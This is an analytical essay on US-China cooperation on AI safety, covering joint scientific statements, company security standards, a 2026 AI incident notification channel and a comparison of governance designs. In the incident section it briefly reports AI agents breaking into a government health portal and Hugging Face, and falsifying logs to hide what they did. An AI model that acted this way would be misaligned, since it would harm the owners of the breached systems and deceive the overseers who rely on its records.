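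The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that common goals can reduce bias by leading people to see two groups as one larger group. In their common in-group identity model, people then extend to former outsiders the favour they show their own side. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 1989, students worked in groups of three, and each group then met another. The researchers used seating and other cues to make some students feel like one group of six and others like six separate people.

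Bias fell among students who felt like one group because they liked the former outsiders more. It also fell among those who felt like separate people, but because they liked their own former teammates less. The first result is clearly better for AI developers, since a safety agreement gains little if each company merely trusts its partners less. Gaertner and Dovidio also found that people needn't give up their old group to join the larger one. An engineer could see herself as both Chinese and a member of an international profession that prevents accidents.

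However, a wider group still has outsiders. If American and Chinese scientists come to see themselves as the people who take the danger seriously, they may become more hostile to colleagues who think it is exaggerated. Officials in each country may also begin to doubt their own scientists' loyalty.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest attempt at this kind of common group. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes their early statements. In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and recommended "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. The next year they compared the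 coordination needed with the efforts that had helped prevent nuclear war.

People from rival countries signed these fairly specific demands. But the scientists had no power to carry them out, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are likely to be worried already. Wasil and Durgin also looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that people in both countries hold these views, but not how many.

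Their examples also show where agreement stops. A 2024 Chinese technical standard cautioned AI companies about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, a warning many American safety researchers would support. But it also treated content that "violates core Socialist values" as a security risk and required companies to suspend users who made three illegal or "unhealthy" requests in a row. Scientists can write a joint statement about runaway AI without agreeing on what people may say, but anyone writing a joint standard for "safe" AI in general would have to settle that question.

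The dialogues may have had some influence through their members. Yao's later role in CnAISDA gave foreign testing institutes a familiar contact, though the Chinese government might have chosen a scientist as eminent as him even without the dialogues.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research problems that more than 100 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on at a meeting in Singapore. It divides them into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A list of research problems is easier to share than a list of rules because it doesn't require anyone to work on them, but this also means it can't stop anyone from being careless.

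Companies have also written rules together. In September 2024, the Chinese firms Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for large language models. They did so through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva group established in 2023 under a United Nations framework. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes the standards as meant to prevent data leaks and tampering with models anywhere in the supply chain.

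When Chinese and American companies write a standard together, it is harder for the Chinese companies to dismiss it as foreign or for the American ones to present it as proof of American virtue. Each company also benefits if its suppliers are secure, so the companies had a reason to cooperate on the standard even without friendly relations. Yet by 2026 Google was sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, so writing one standard together evidently didn't end the commercial rivalry. GZERO Media had expected rivalry between the governments to continue too, and hoped only that the standard would help the two countries' industries work together later.

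### Telling a rival about an accident

The governments' own effort in 2026 was narrower. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* relays a South China Morning Post report that the two sides had planned formal negotiations after a summit in May but disagreed about their scope and timing. They eventually held the first AI discussion as part of trade talks in New York.

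Incident notification is meant to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for notification could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government health portal as well as Hugging Face. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

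A notice that an incident was an accident is useful only if the other government can believe it. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe the US government reports 90 per cent of accidents and would falsely report 30 per cent of attacks as accidents. If a notice arrives, their estimate of the probability of an attack should fall from 50 to 25 per cent. If no notice arrives, it should rise to about 88 per cent.

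Silence is therefore more alarming on a channel that people trust. This is dangerous because the US government could easily be silent only because nobody has told it about the accident. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord commits its signatories to find and fix problems but doesn't require them to tell a regulator. The company may not know about the accident either. At Hugging Face, for example, the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done.

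Lee and Hedlin describe different obstacles in China. Its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, but several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI and no specialised body brings their knowledge together. The American testing centre has that role, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute. Triolo thinks both governments would first need reporting rules at home and some technical staff to run the channel. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported.

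The United States and China hadn't publicly settled what counts as an incident by the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The investor Stephen Wu asked, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. A stolen model is a good test because the company that lost it would want to keep the theft quiet, and its government might suspect that the people it was supposed to warn were behind it.

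Before the meeting, officials hoped to finish a basic framework and leave the operating details for later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Bucknall and colleagues would probably consider this exchange easier than joint testing, because officials can describe a procedure without sharing dangerous results.

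Trump and Xi reached a different agreement in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe a way to check compliance, and it is hard to think of one, because a person can press a button without understanding what the machine has recommended.

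Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks at the meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account that day, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the two countries *can* notify each other of AI threats through Bessent's dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. None of these accounts mentions the opening of a dedicated incident channel, so it was unclear after Shenzhen whether the channel existed beyond an agreement and contacts between a few officials.

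On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The meeting went ahead and the leaders were friendly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Rivals can evidently discuss accidents while one of them tightens chip restrictions on the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what the US-China relationship allows, because China is close enough to think it can catch up.

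Even so, giving a warning takes little effort. In Weisel's experiment, students who first had a chance to help another group did less harm to it later, and sending a notice about a dangerous flaw would give officials a similar chance. But these officials have distrusted each other for years, and some will worry that by sending a warning they would reveal weaknesses in their own systems. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides can protect sensitive information.

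### How the designs compare

The table compares the five designs. "Shared values" means political values, and the last column gives each design's status after the Shenzhen meeting.

| Design | Who can enter | Shared values needed? | Means of checking | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Any country that regulates AI to the agreed standard and may have to restrict trade with uncertified countries | No | The IAIO reviews laws and their enforcement | Proposal |
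| US–China-led halt | Any state may join, but the United States and China control the council | No, but members must fear superintelligence enough to stop | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and intelligence | Draft that no government has adopted |
| Limited technical cooperation | Partners choose one another for each project | No | Depends on the project; partners agree what each may see | Common among researchers, limited between governments |
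| Joint authorship | Scientists by invitation, companies through a standards group | No, but a common goal helps | Usually none for statements; the users of a standard can test against it | Several joint statements and work on company standards |
| Incident notification | The United States and China | No | Reports from companies, which American federal law doesn't specifically require | Agreed in September 2026; no public confirmation that it is operating |

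None of the designs requires a government to become a democracy, which was the condition China was least likely to meet. But certification still excludes countries with weak regulation, and the incident channel excludes all but two governments, even though an accident could just as easily hit a hospital in Indonesia. The channel could admit a third country with little downside, whereas a third member of the executive council would have a veto.

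The less demanding designs could also prepare countries for the more demanding ones. A halt would need verification methods that both countries trust, and they could develop these together before agreeing to stop anything. The incident channel needs a definition of an incident, which is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can safely write. If American and Chinese officials can't agree on whether that definition includes a stolen model, they are unlikely to agree on who may inspect a data centre.
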